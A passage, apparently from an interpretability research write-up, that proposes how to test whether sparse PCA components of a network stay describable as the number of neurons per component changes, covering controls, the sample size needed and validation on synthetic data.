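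A direct test would fit components that use k = 1, 4, 16, 64 or all neurons, then apply the naming and swapping tests at each setting. It would also need random groups of k neurons as a control, since any short list may be easier to describe. The person or model writing the descriptions should see only the texts, so that a short list of neurons can't influence the result. Repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from individual words.

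The test also needs enough components. If naming scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two values of k with 80% probability takes about 100 components at each value. A single layer may not have that many distinct sparse components, so the test would probably have to combine several layers.

Researchers could also check the tests themselves on artificial data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model built from about 16,000 known features to check whether six common SAE measures rise with the true quality of an SAE. For sparse PCA, researchers could build activations from known groups of neurons, with some neurons in several groups, and check whether the components with the best naming scores also recover the groups correctly.
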